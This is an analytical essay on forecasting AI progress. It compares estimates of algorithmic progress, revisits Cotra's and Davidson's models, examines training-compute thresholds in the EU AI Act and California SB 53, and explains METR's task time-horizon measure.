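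Later studies estimated faster algorithmic progress. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months in image recognition, the same field Cotra had relied on. In 2024 Ho and colleagues used results from hundreds of language models to estimate how much less compute a newer model needed to predict text equally well. They estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8x a year, and that the total gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

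*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists that estimate beside two others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, and a study of model prices found about threefold. The three numbers are close but don't measure the same thing. Ho and colleagues estimated the compute needed for training, while the price study looked at the cost of running a finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

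### Thirty per cent or two hundred

In a February 2026 retrospective, Scott Alexander writes that Bio Anchors' forecast was too late mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but by Epoch AI's figures they improved by about 200%, or threefold. Training compute grew 3.6x a year, so effective compute grew 10.7x a year. Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow only 3.6x a year.

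He describes the gap as twelve orders of magnitude, roughly from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵. Closing the gap takes about 22 years at 3.6x a year (12 / log₁₀(3.6)) and about 12 years at 10.7x. A forecaster starting in 2020 would therefore get 2042 or 2032, respectively.

On these figures, Alexander is right that methods mattered most. The assumed growth of 3.6x a year includes 30% a year from better methods, which leaves 2.8x for compute. Correcting only the methods figure cuts the wait from 22 years to 13, while correcting only the compute figure cuts it to 18. Cotra assumed slower progress in methods than her source reported, but that explains less than half of the error in methods. If she had used the source's 16-month halving time, the wait would still have been 18 years, because image recognition had improved more slowly than language models later did.

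Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet was an easy target, and researchers had already made the easy gains on it. Some readers had doubted this input much earlier. Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had spent her time on the wrong things, and two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn guessed that methods would improve faster than she assumed. Hobbhahn also objected that using single fixed values for such uncertain rates made her forecast look more certain than it was.

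### Two uses of 3.6x

Alexander uses 3.6x both for the observed growth in compute and for the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson expected. He credits his comparison to John Crox, who updated Davidson's model in 2025 with Epoch AI's data. But Crox's own totals are about 12x for the observed growth in effective compute and 2.5x for the original assumption.

The difference between 12x and 10.7x is minor, since Crox took compute growth as four- to fivefold. The 2.5x comes from the settings of Davidson's interactive model. In it, each year spending on chips rose 19% as a share of the world economy, the share of chips used for training rose 55%, and the economy grew 3%, which together make 1.9x. Research effort on software grew 18% a year plus population growth, and every doubling of effort produced 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency grew about 1.24x a year. Multiplying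 1.9x by 1.24x gives nearly 2.4x, and the rest comes from slowly improving hardware.

Alexander's 3.6x looks more like Cotra's forecast for the years before 2025. She forecast that spending on a training run would rise from about $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, or 2.2x a year. Including her assumptions for chip prices and methods gives about 3.8x. After 2025 she forecast slower growth in spending, which lowers the total to 2.4x, close to Davidson's figure. Alexander may have applied her faster early growth rate to the whole period, or he may have repeated Epoch's 3.6x in the wrong place.

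The choice matters. At 2.5x a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which from 2020 gives 2050. That is much closer to Cotra's published median of 2052 than the 2042 implied by Alexander's figure. It also changes how to share out the blame:

| | Alexander's figures | Davidson's settings and Crox's update |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 3.6x a year, 22 years | 2.5x a year, 30 years |
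| Correct only the methods | 8.3x, 13 years | 6.0x, 15 years |
| Correct only the compute | 4.7x, 18 years | 5.0x, 17 years |
| Correct both | 10.7x, 12 years | 12x, 11 years |

The two corrections are nearly equal in the right-hand column, so Alexander's conclusion that algorithms were "where all the action was" depends on his higher starting rate.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 model kept effective compute as the unit and added feedback. In the model, as AI becomes more useful, investors pay for larger training runs, and AI systems take over part of the research that improves chips and algorithms. Effective compute therefore grows faster as human-level AI approaches, whereas Cotra had mostly assumed steady trends. The model covers only improvements to existing kinds of machine learning, not the discovery of a new kind.

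Training compute corrected for better algorithms also needs a threshold, and Davidson's central setting was 10³⁶ FLOP, using 2022 algorithms, for AI able to do every task in the economy. He assumed that AI able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, would need about four orders of magnitude less, and expected going from 20% to 100% to take around three years. The feedback moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. The version that Crox started from gave full automation in about 2040.

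Crox raised the growth rates in Davidson's model to match Epoch's data. For software, he had research effort grow 2.4x a year. With 1.25 doublings of software efficiency per doubling of effort, this gives the observed threefold annual gain (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). He also lowered the threshold for automating all AI research tasks to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could already automate about 2.5% of these tasks. He then calculated the remaining distance to 100% from Davidson's model, which puts six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100%.

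| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| Lower threshold only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Alexander reports that the model gives 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers, but he leaves out that the threshold changed too. With the new growth rates and the old threshold, the model gives late 2034.

### Growth rate or threshold

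In Davidson's model, the threshold was the larger error, accounting for eight years, compared with a little over five for the growth rates. In the simple formula, the growth rates matter more. Raising growth from 2.5x to 12x a year shortens the time needed to cover twelve orders of magnitude by 19 years, while removing 3.7 orders of magnitude from the gap at 2.5x a year shortens it by nine.

The two calculations disagree because of the feedback. The formula keeps the slow original rate for thirty years, while in Davidson's model that rate applies only until investors and AI researchers raise it, so an error in the rate has less time to accumulate. Anyone who expects AI to do much of AI research therefore has reason to worry more about the threshold than Alexander does.

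Epoch AI could compare the assumed growth rates with what companies actually spent and trained, and the rates were certainly too low. The threshold for full automation was probably too high, but nobody can check it until full automation happens. Crox's lower figure depends on his estimate of 2.5%, which he admitted was hard to ground in data, and he considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much error growth rates alone can introduce into a forecast. Its forecasters estimated chip prices, training spending and improvements in algorithms. Replacing Cotra's estimates with theirs, while keeping her thresholds, moves the median date from about 2050 to about 2090. Even their high estimate for the most expensive training run of 2025 was only $70 million, though Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, trained in 2022, cost about $50 million.

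### A reply to the retrospective

A critic of Alexander's half-defence of Bio Anchors thought the compute threshold had no connection to reality, and rejected the idea that one bad number had spoiled a good method. The critic argued that rough estimates work when every input is off by a factor of about two, because errors of that size partly cancel. An answer built from five such inputs is usually correct to within a factor of five, but the calculation fails if even one input has no connection to reality.

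Alexander had defended the thresholds by pointing out that the highest and lowest anchors offset each other, so the forecast hardly changes if one keeps only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days. The critic compared this to an economist who predicts growth of 2.5% but gives a 10% chance to the return of Christ and another 10% to a visit from generous aliens. The extremes cancel, but a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the rest of the economist's forecast.

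This is a fair objection to treating the average as confirmation of the middle anchor, but it doesn't show that the anchor is wrong. Crox's threshold of 2 × 10³² FLOP is near the lower middle of Cotra's range, between her short-horizon and genome anchors.

The critic also disputed Alexander's claim that progress since 2020 had come from compute and steady improvements in its use. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress came from reasoning models, which use more compute on each answer. Cotra's model didn't measure the compute used to answer questions, and the critic saw the shift to reasoning models as just the sort of change Yudkowsky had warned about.

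Alexander had already considered reasoning models and thought their effect too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. The available estimate, from Ho and Berg (2025), supports him on the size of the effect. It equates the switch to reasoning models with about ten times more training compute, which is one order of magnitude, or roughly one year of growth at 10.7x per year. But reasoning models also cost much more to run, and a unit based on training compute leaves that out.

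### One multiplier or many

All these calculations assume that using a better algorithm is equivalent to multiplying compute by a fixed factor. A method that gives a tenfold gain to a student with one graphics card should then give the same gain to a company with 100,000 of them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that it fails for the most important improvements.

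The gain from a new algorithm can be defined as a function f(C) of training compute C. A model trained with the new algorithm using C / f(C) compute performs as well as one trained with the old algorithm using C. Effective compute is a single quantity only if f(C) is the same at every scale of compute.

Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, replaced its parts one by one with older versions, and measured how much more compute each change required. Most improvements individually saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together, including the gain from the modern network design, predicted a total of 21.7x, while the full set delivered only 7.9x.

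The exception was that switch, from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one step at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind the GPT models. For an easy target in text prediction, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. For a harder target that took both networks more training, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 gives a gain of 352x. Adopting Hoffmann's balance between model size and training text instead of Kaplan's is another improvement that matters more at large scale, and it adds 3.7x. Everything else adds 2.6x:

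352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

That gain is within a factor of seven of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, and 88% of it, measured in orders of magnitude, depends on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a tiny training run by current standards, the total gain is only about 20x, which is smaller than the gain from faster chips over a decade of Moore's law.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains larger and larger Transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which is worth a constant factor of two. These models seem to gain 63% a year from better algorithms when compared with an LSTM, but nothing after the initial doubling when compared with an ordinary Transformer. The 63% appears even though nobody has invented anything new, because compute is growing and the LSTM uses it less efficiently.

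This makes it risky to forecast compute and algorithms separately and multiply them. The 63% yearly gain over an LSTM assumes that compute grows 4.1x a year. If a shortage of chips or money cut that growth to 2x, the gain would fall to about 27%. A forecaster who lowered the growth in compute but kept a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would set the date too early.

The experiments' obvious weakness is their small scale. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's size, so the 352x figure depends on extending the curves across several orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues report that small changes in the LSTM curve alter the exact multiplier. They did not test better training data, and their study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to estimate algorithmic progress from benchmark scores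 instead, but it had too few suitable models at different scales to test whether the gains depend on compute.

### At the frontier and behind it

Algorithmic progress also looks much faster for developers who are catching up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates, from scores on a general index of ability, that the least compute needed to reach a given score has fallen about 60× a year, halving every two months. This rate is a poor basis for forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, because developers can train on an existing model's answers to match it, but nobody can do that for an ability no model has yet.

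*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most of the progress at the frontier to compute. Frontier compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 (3.7 orders of magnitude), while improvements that all developers shared had the same effect as a 7.5x increase in compute (0.9 orders of magnitude). Alexander's yearly rates of 3.6x and 3.0x would make the two contributions almost equal. Improvements that companies keep to themselves may explain part of the difference, since some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same level.

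Here is how long the twelve orders of magnitude would take if compute grew 3.6x a year and algorithms improved at each of the rates so far:

| Source of the rate | Gain a year | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption, in Alexander's version | 1.3x | 18 years |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7x | 15 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language models at frontier scale | 2.1x | 14 years |
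| Erdil and Besiroglu, image recognition | 2.5x | 13 years |
| Ho and colleagues, language models | 2.8x | 12 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4x | 10 years |
| MIRI, catching up with existing models | 60x | 5 years |

Apart from the top and bottom rows, the estimates differ by only about five years. A forecaster in 2020 who chose any of them would have made a much smaller error than Cotra, if the gains continued at the same rate over the whole gap.

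### Cheaper work and harder work

Even a perfect measurement of efficiency would not show whether enough copies of a weak model can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that they can. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, as some number would if research ability were a single quantity.

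He therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of that work AI does per unit of compute. Compute here means what is used to run automated researchers, not training compute.

Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. In his model, this requires each doubling of research effort to more than double efficiency, because otherwise each round of improvement leads to a smaller one. He estimates that efficiency grows 2.5x a year while research staff grows about 2.4x. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, barely above the required 1. Capability also has to improve fast enough, and his estimate for that is 3.45, well above the minimum.

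Growth in algorithmic efficiency, the input Cotra studied least in 2020, matters most here. Published estimates of it differ by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from the published ranges, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of all runs, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs combined.

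## Training compute as a threshold in law, 2023 to 2026

The drafters of a law that applies only to models trained with more than a fixed number of FLOP are predicting that the models worth regulating will be above that number for as long as the law is in force. *The Closing Window* (2026) breaks this prediction into two assumptions: developers need large, monitored clusters of chips to train advanced models, and models below the threshold remain harmless. Cotra and Davidson adjusted their thresholds to account for better algorithms, but a threshold in a statute stays the same until somebody amends it.

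### The thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must then evaluate it, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 2026, still gives the 10²⁵ threshold.

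California's law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks.

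| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | Status in December 2026 | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Revoked | – |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force, with Commission enforcement since August | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | The legislature, with yearly official advice due from January 2027 |

Growth in training compute is a reason to raise a fixed threshold, while progress in algorithms is a reason to lower it. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. To keep the EU threshold as close to the frontier as it was in December 2023, when negotiators agreed the Act, the Commission would have had to raise it 125-fold by December 2026, from 10²⁵ to 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, catching every model as able as those at the 2023 threshold would have meant lowering it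 27-fold, to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which could justify either change.

The existing threshold already classifies some models oddly. LLaMa-3.1-405B is above it, while DeepSeek-V3 is below it despite doing better in most of DeepSeek's own tests.

### Counting the models

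Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how many notable models would pass each threshold. A model is notable if it is state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important. Epoch first estimated the compute of each year's largest training run from spending on its chips, the computing speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assumed that the training compute of other notable models would be distributed below that maximum much as it had been since 2010, and that the number of notable models would grow 18% a year. Epoch sampled from this distribution to estimate how many models would exceed a given threshold.

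In their median scenario, 10 models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The scenario assumes that training compute keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, which requires a $200 billion cluster in 2030. Varying the pace of investment and the number of competitors gives a range of 10 to 80 models in 2027 and 61 to 528 in 2030. To test the method, they applied a simpler version to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would appear above four thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average.

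The known count is much lower than the projection. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries and ends in mid-2025. It puts only xAI's Grok-3 and, as a speculative estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 above 10²⁶. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, brings the count to three.

This shortfall is weak evidence against the projection, because developers have disclosed so little since early 2025. Some older entries could also be misclassified. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but this method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the true figure could be above 10²⁶. Hardware is no longer much of an obstacle to training runs of that size. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days if it ran as efficiently as Meta's chips did for LLaMa.

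*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the lower EU threshold by the end of 2028. Stan (2026) reported in July that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At that staffing level, there would be about three to nine models per employee.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study prepared for the Commission, had recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. They thought 10²⁵ caught too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk, and wanted regulators to focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced.

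### A better model from a smaller training run

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest case of a model that improved on its predecessor with less training compute. It probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Continuing the hundredfold growth in compute between earlier GPT generations would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

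Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to advances in post-training, which improves how a model answers after pre-training has taught it to predict text. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training reasoning models, largely based on reinforcement learning, then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pre-training compute needed for the same performance roughly tenfold, though the estimate relies on limited data and depends on the benchmark.

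In Epoch AI's illustration, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million and $2 million would produce an equally good model, for about a ninth of the total cost. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and training data, and OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic's success in coding.

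A tenfold reduction in training compute is enough to bring a model below a legal threshold. If GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an equally good model could have used less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If GPT-4.5's training compute was closer to Grok 4's, as another of Epoch AI's cost estimates suggests, an equally good model could have fallen below California's threshold of 10²⁶. OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute, so this doesn't establish which thresholds GPT-5 passes.

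Both laws count post-training compute, but this doesn't fix the problem because they give every FLOP the same weight. In Epoch AI's example, a better way of spending $2 million replaced $180 million of pre-training.

The effect may have been temporary. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and further growth would then require much larger budgets. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders still can't tell whether it did. In September 2026, after a year of new models, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

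### Inference and distillation

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by spending more inference compute. The model can reason at greater length, or produce many answers and pick the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, with illustrative figures, that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses these methods. Writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning before answering takes about a thousand times as much compute as writing 100, but none of this compute counts toward the legal threshold.

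*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance. Inference would be hard to include in a threshold that applies before release, because users can choose how long a model reasons for each question. Regulators could instead ask cloud companies to monitor inference, but this would mean watching what people do with the models, which raises privacy problems that monitoring a training run does not.

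Distillation causes a different problem for compute thresholds, because a small model acquires some of a large model's abilities without repeating its training. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) reports that, for reasoning, distilling a large model into a small one is cheaper and more effective than applying reinforcement learning directly to the small one.

The EU has tried to close this gap. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines count the compute used to train the original model towards a distilled version's total. This is workable when a company distils its own model. But a company that trains on the answers of a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used, and Erben and colleagues point out that auditors would struggle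 to tell whether a dataset contains text from another model, let alone which one. California's definition of a frontier model doesn't mention distillation.

Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the EU guidelines, a modified model counts as a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the original compute.

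### Hooker's objection and the first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She called fixed thresholds shortsighted and thought they would probably fail to reduce risk, partly because developers can greatly improve a model after its main training run.

Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened. They defend compute thresholds because regulators need something they can measure before a model exists, and they consider the alternatives worse. A developer can estimate compute from the training plan, before there is a model to benchmark. Erben and colleagues think a developer would usually know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will exceed a threshold.

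Regulators can also check an estimate of training compute in two ways. One multiplies the number of chips, their peak speed, the length of the run and the share of peak speed achieved. The other uses the formula 6 × parameters × training tokens. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

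On this view, the threshold only selects which models to examine, and the examination determines how dangerous they are. That answers part of Hooker's criticism. If the threshold selects too many models, the regulator wastes time, and the Commission can raise it. But missing a dangerous model does more harm, and a higher threshold makes that more likely. The Commission can reduce this risk by designating smaller models, but it has to notice them first. California's legislature acknowledged the problem in SB 53, writing that models behind the frontier may also come to pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

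Erben and colleagues also suggest a moving threshold, for instance one order of magnitude below the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, that would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable, and lawmakers would not have to guess how large future training runs will be. But it would release older models from the rules when a competitor trained a larger one, even though the older models were no safer than before. Hooker's objection is therefore stronger against a law meant to catch every model above a given level of danger than against one meant to give officials an early look at the newest models.

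### Chips and gigawatts

Many forecasters now count a company's chips or the electrical power of its data centres. These are easier to observe than training runs, and they include the compute used for experiments, reinforcement learning and inference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's published power capacity into the equivalent number of H100 chips:

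| End of year | Power | H100 equivalents | H100 equivalents per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 | 670,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | 890,000 |

Newer chips do more computation per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years while its electrical power grew less than tenfold. A forecaster who used gigawatts alone would have underestimated the growth in compute by almost half.

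Neither unit indicates how large the next model will be. At the efficiency Meta achieved, 1.7 million H100s could do about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for some 40 training runs the size of Grok 4's. Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training that year. GPT-4.5's training probably cost between $200 million and $500 million, or 4 to 10% of that amount. A company can therefore train a much larger model without buying more chips, and its next model may be smaller even if it doubles the number it has.

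Ownership can also be a poor guide to how much computing power an AI developer uses. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but its laboratory DeepMind probably uses less than half of that. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, to its competitor Anthropic.

Growth in a leading company's chips also can't be extrapolated indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years. Soon after that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's.

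## The length of human tasks as a measure of AI, 2025 to 2026

Training compute, chips and gigawatts measure the inputs to an AI system. In March 2025 METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed a unit for what a system can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. (METR later added the word "Software" to the title.) The time horizon is unrelated to Cotra's horizon length.

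### Timing people, then testing models

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that took people between one second and 16 hours. METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience and asked them to work as fast as they could, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the effect of one very slow person. If METR had no reliable human times for a task, it usually used an expert's estimate.

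Each model then attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. The Elo formula for chess has the same shape, so it may help to think of the model and the task as two players.

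Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks and 20% of its attempts at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The long tasks take 16 times as long and the odds are 16 times worse, so β is 1 and every doubling of length halves the odds. Two doublings, from 15 minutes to one hour, make the odds even, so the 50% time horizon is one hour. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and the 99% horizon on the same curve is only about 36 seconds. Real results don't fit a curve exactly, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable.

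A time horizon of one hour refers to how long the task takes a person, not how long the model works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a one-hour horizon doesn't imply an even chance on every one-hour task. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

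The time horizon of leading models released since 2019 had doubled about every seven months, and possibly every four months in 2024. METR's paper announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), said that if the trend continued, AI systems would be able to carry out month-long projects by the end of the decade.

### What the unit improves on

Scores on an ordinary benchmark can't exceed 100%, and models often get close to that within a few years. The essay *interpreting the metr time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast the benchmark scores of much later models, because tests hard enough for them don't exist yet. Time horizons put results from different tests on one scale, so METR could plot GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same chart as models that write complex programs.

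Task length also reflects improvements from every source. On METR's revised tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was 61 times as long as GPT-4's, although its training compute was probably less than ten times as large. A forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed most of that gain.

In chess, Kurzweil's extrapolation of ratings gave a more accurate date than extrapolations from computing speed. Time horizons are the closest thing general AI has to a chess rating. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. But nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to human-level AI. In METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limits, one of the paper's main authors used a working month (167 hours) as a milestone. He also thought there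 was a good argument that AGI would have an infinite time horizon, in which case no finite threshold would be right.

### Time Horizon 1.1

METR (2026) released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The tasks it removed or changed were mostly confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The number of tasks estimated to take at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human completion times for only five of the 31.

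The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The models were the same as before, but lower early values and higher recent ones made the trend steeper:

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time | Growth a year | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 3.6 years |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6-fold | 3.0 years |
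| Since 2023 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 2.4 years |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days | 10-fold | 2.0 years |
| Since 2024 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold | 1.6 years |

A hundredfold rise would take a model from tasks that take people an hour and 40 minutes to tasks that take them a working month. The choice of period changes the estimated wait for that rise more than the choice of tasks does, and together they change it by two years.

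METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. When it used the old values for the earliest models, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days.

### Running out of hard tasks

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was too capable for the suite to measure well. No task was longer than 30 hours, and the model solved some of the hardest, so it was difficult to set an upper limit on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

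| Model | Estimate published | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | January 2026 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | 13 |
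| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours | – | – |

The two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 are 3.7 doublings apart, or 16 months of progress at a doubling every 131 days.

METR had first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14 and a half hours. In March it found that a penalty term in its calculation had made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the table are probably a little high.

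When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. It then added no new models to the chart for six months.

### Longer tasks and judgment

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 20, uses much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports the main results: the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

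Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in early 2025, so reaching a 40-hour working week required 5.3 doublings. At the original trend of seven months per doubling, a model would have got there in early 2028, about 18 months after OpenAI released Astra. At the faster rate that Kwa and colleagues saw in 2024, the date would have been November 2026, which is nearly right. The new human times are mostly estimates, but even if they are twice as long as they should be, the seven-month trend still gives a date nearly a year too late.

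Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", so a design apparently didn't have to be useful to meet the bar. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

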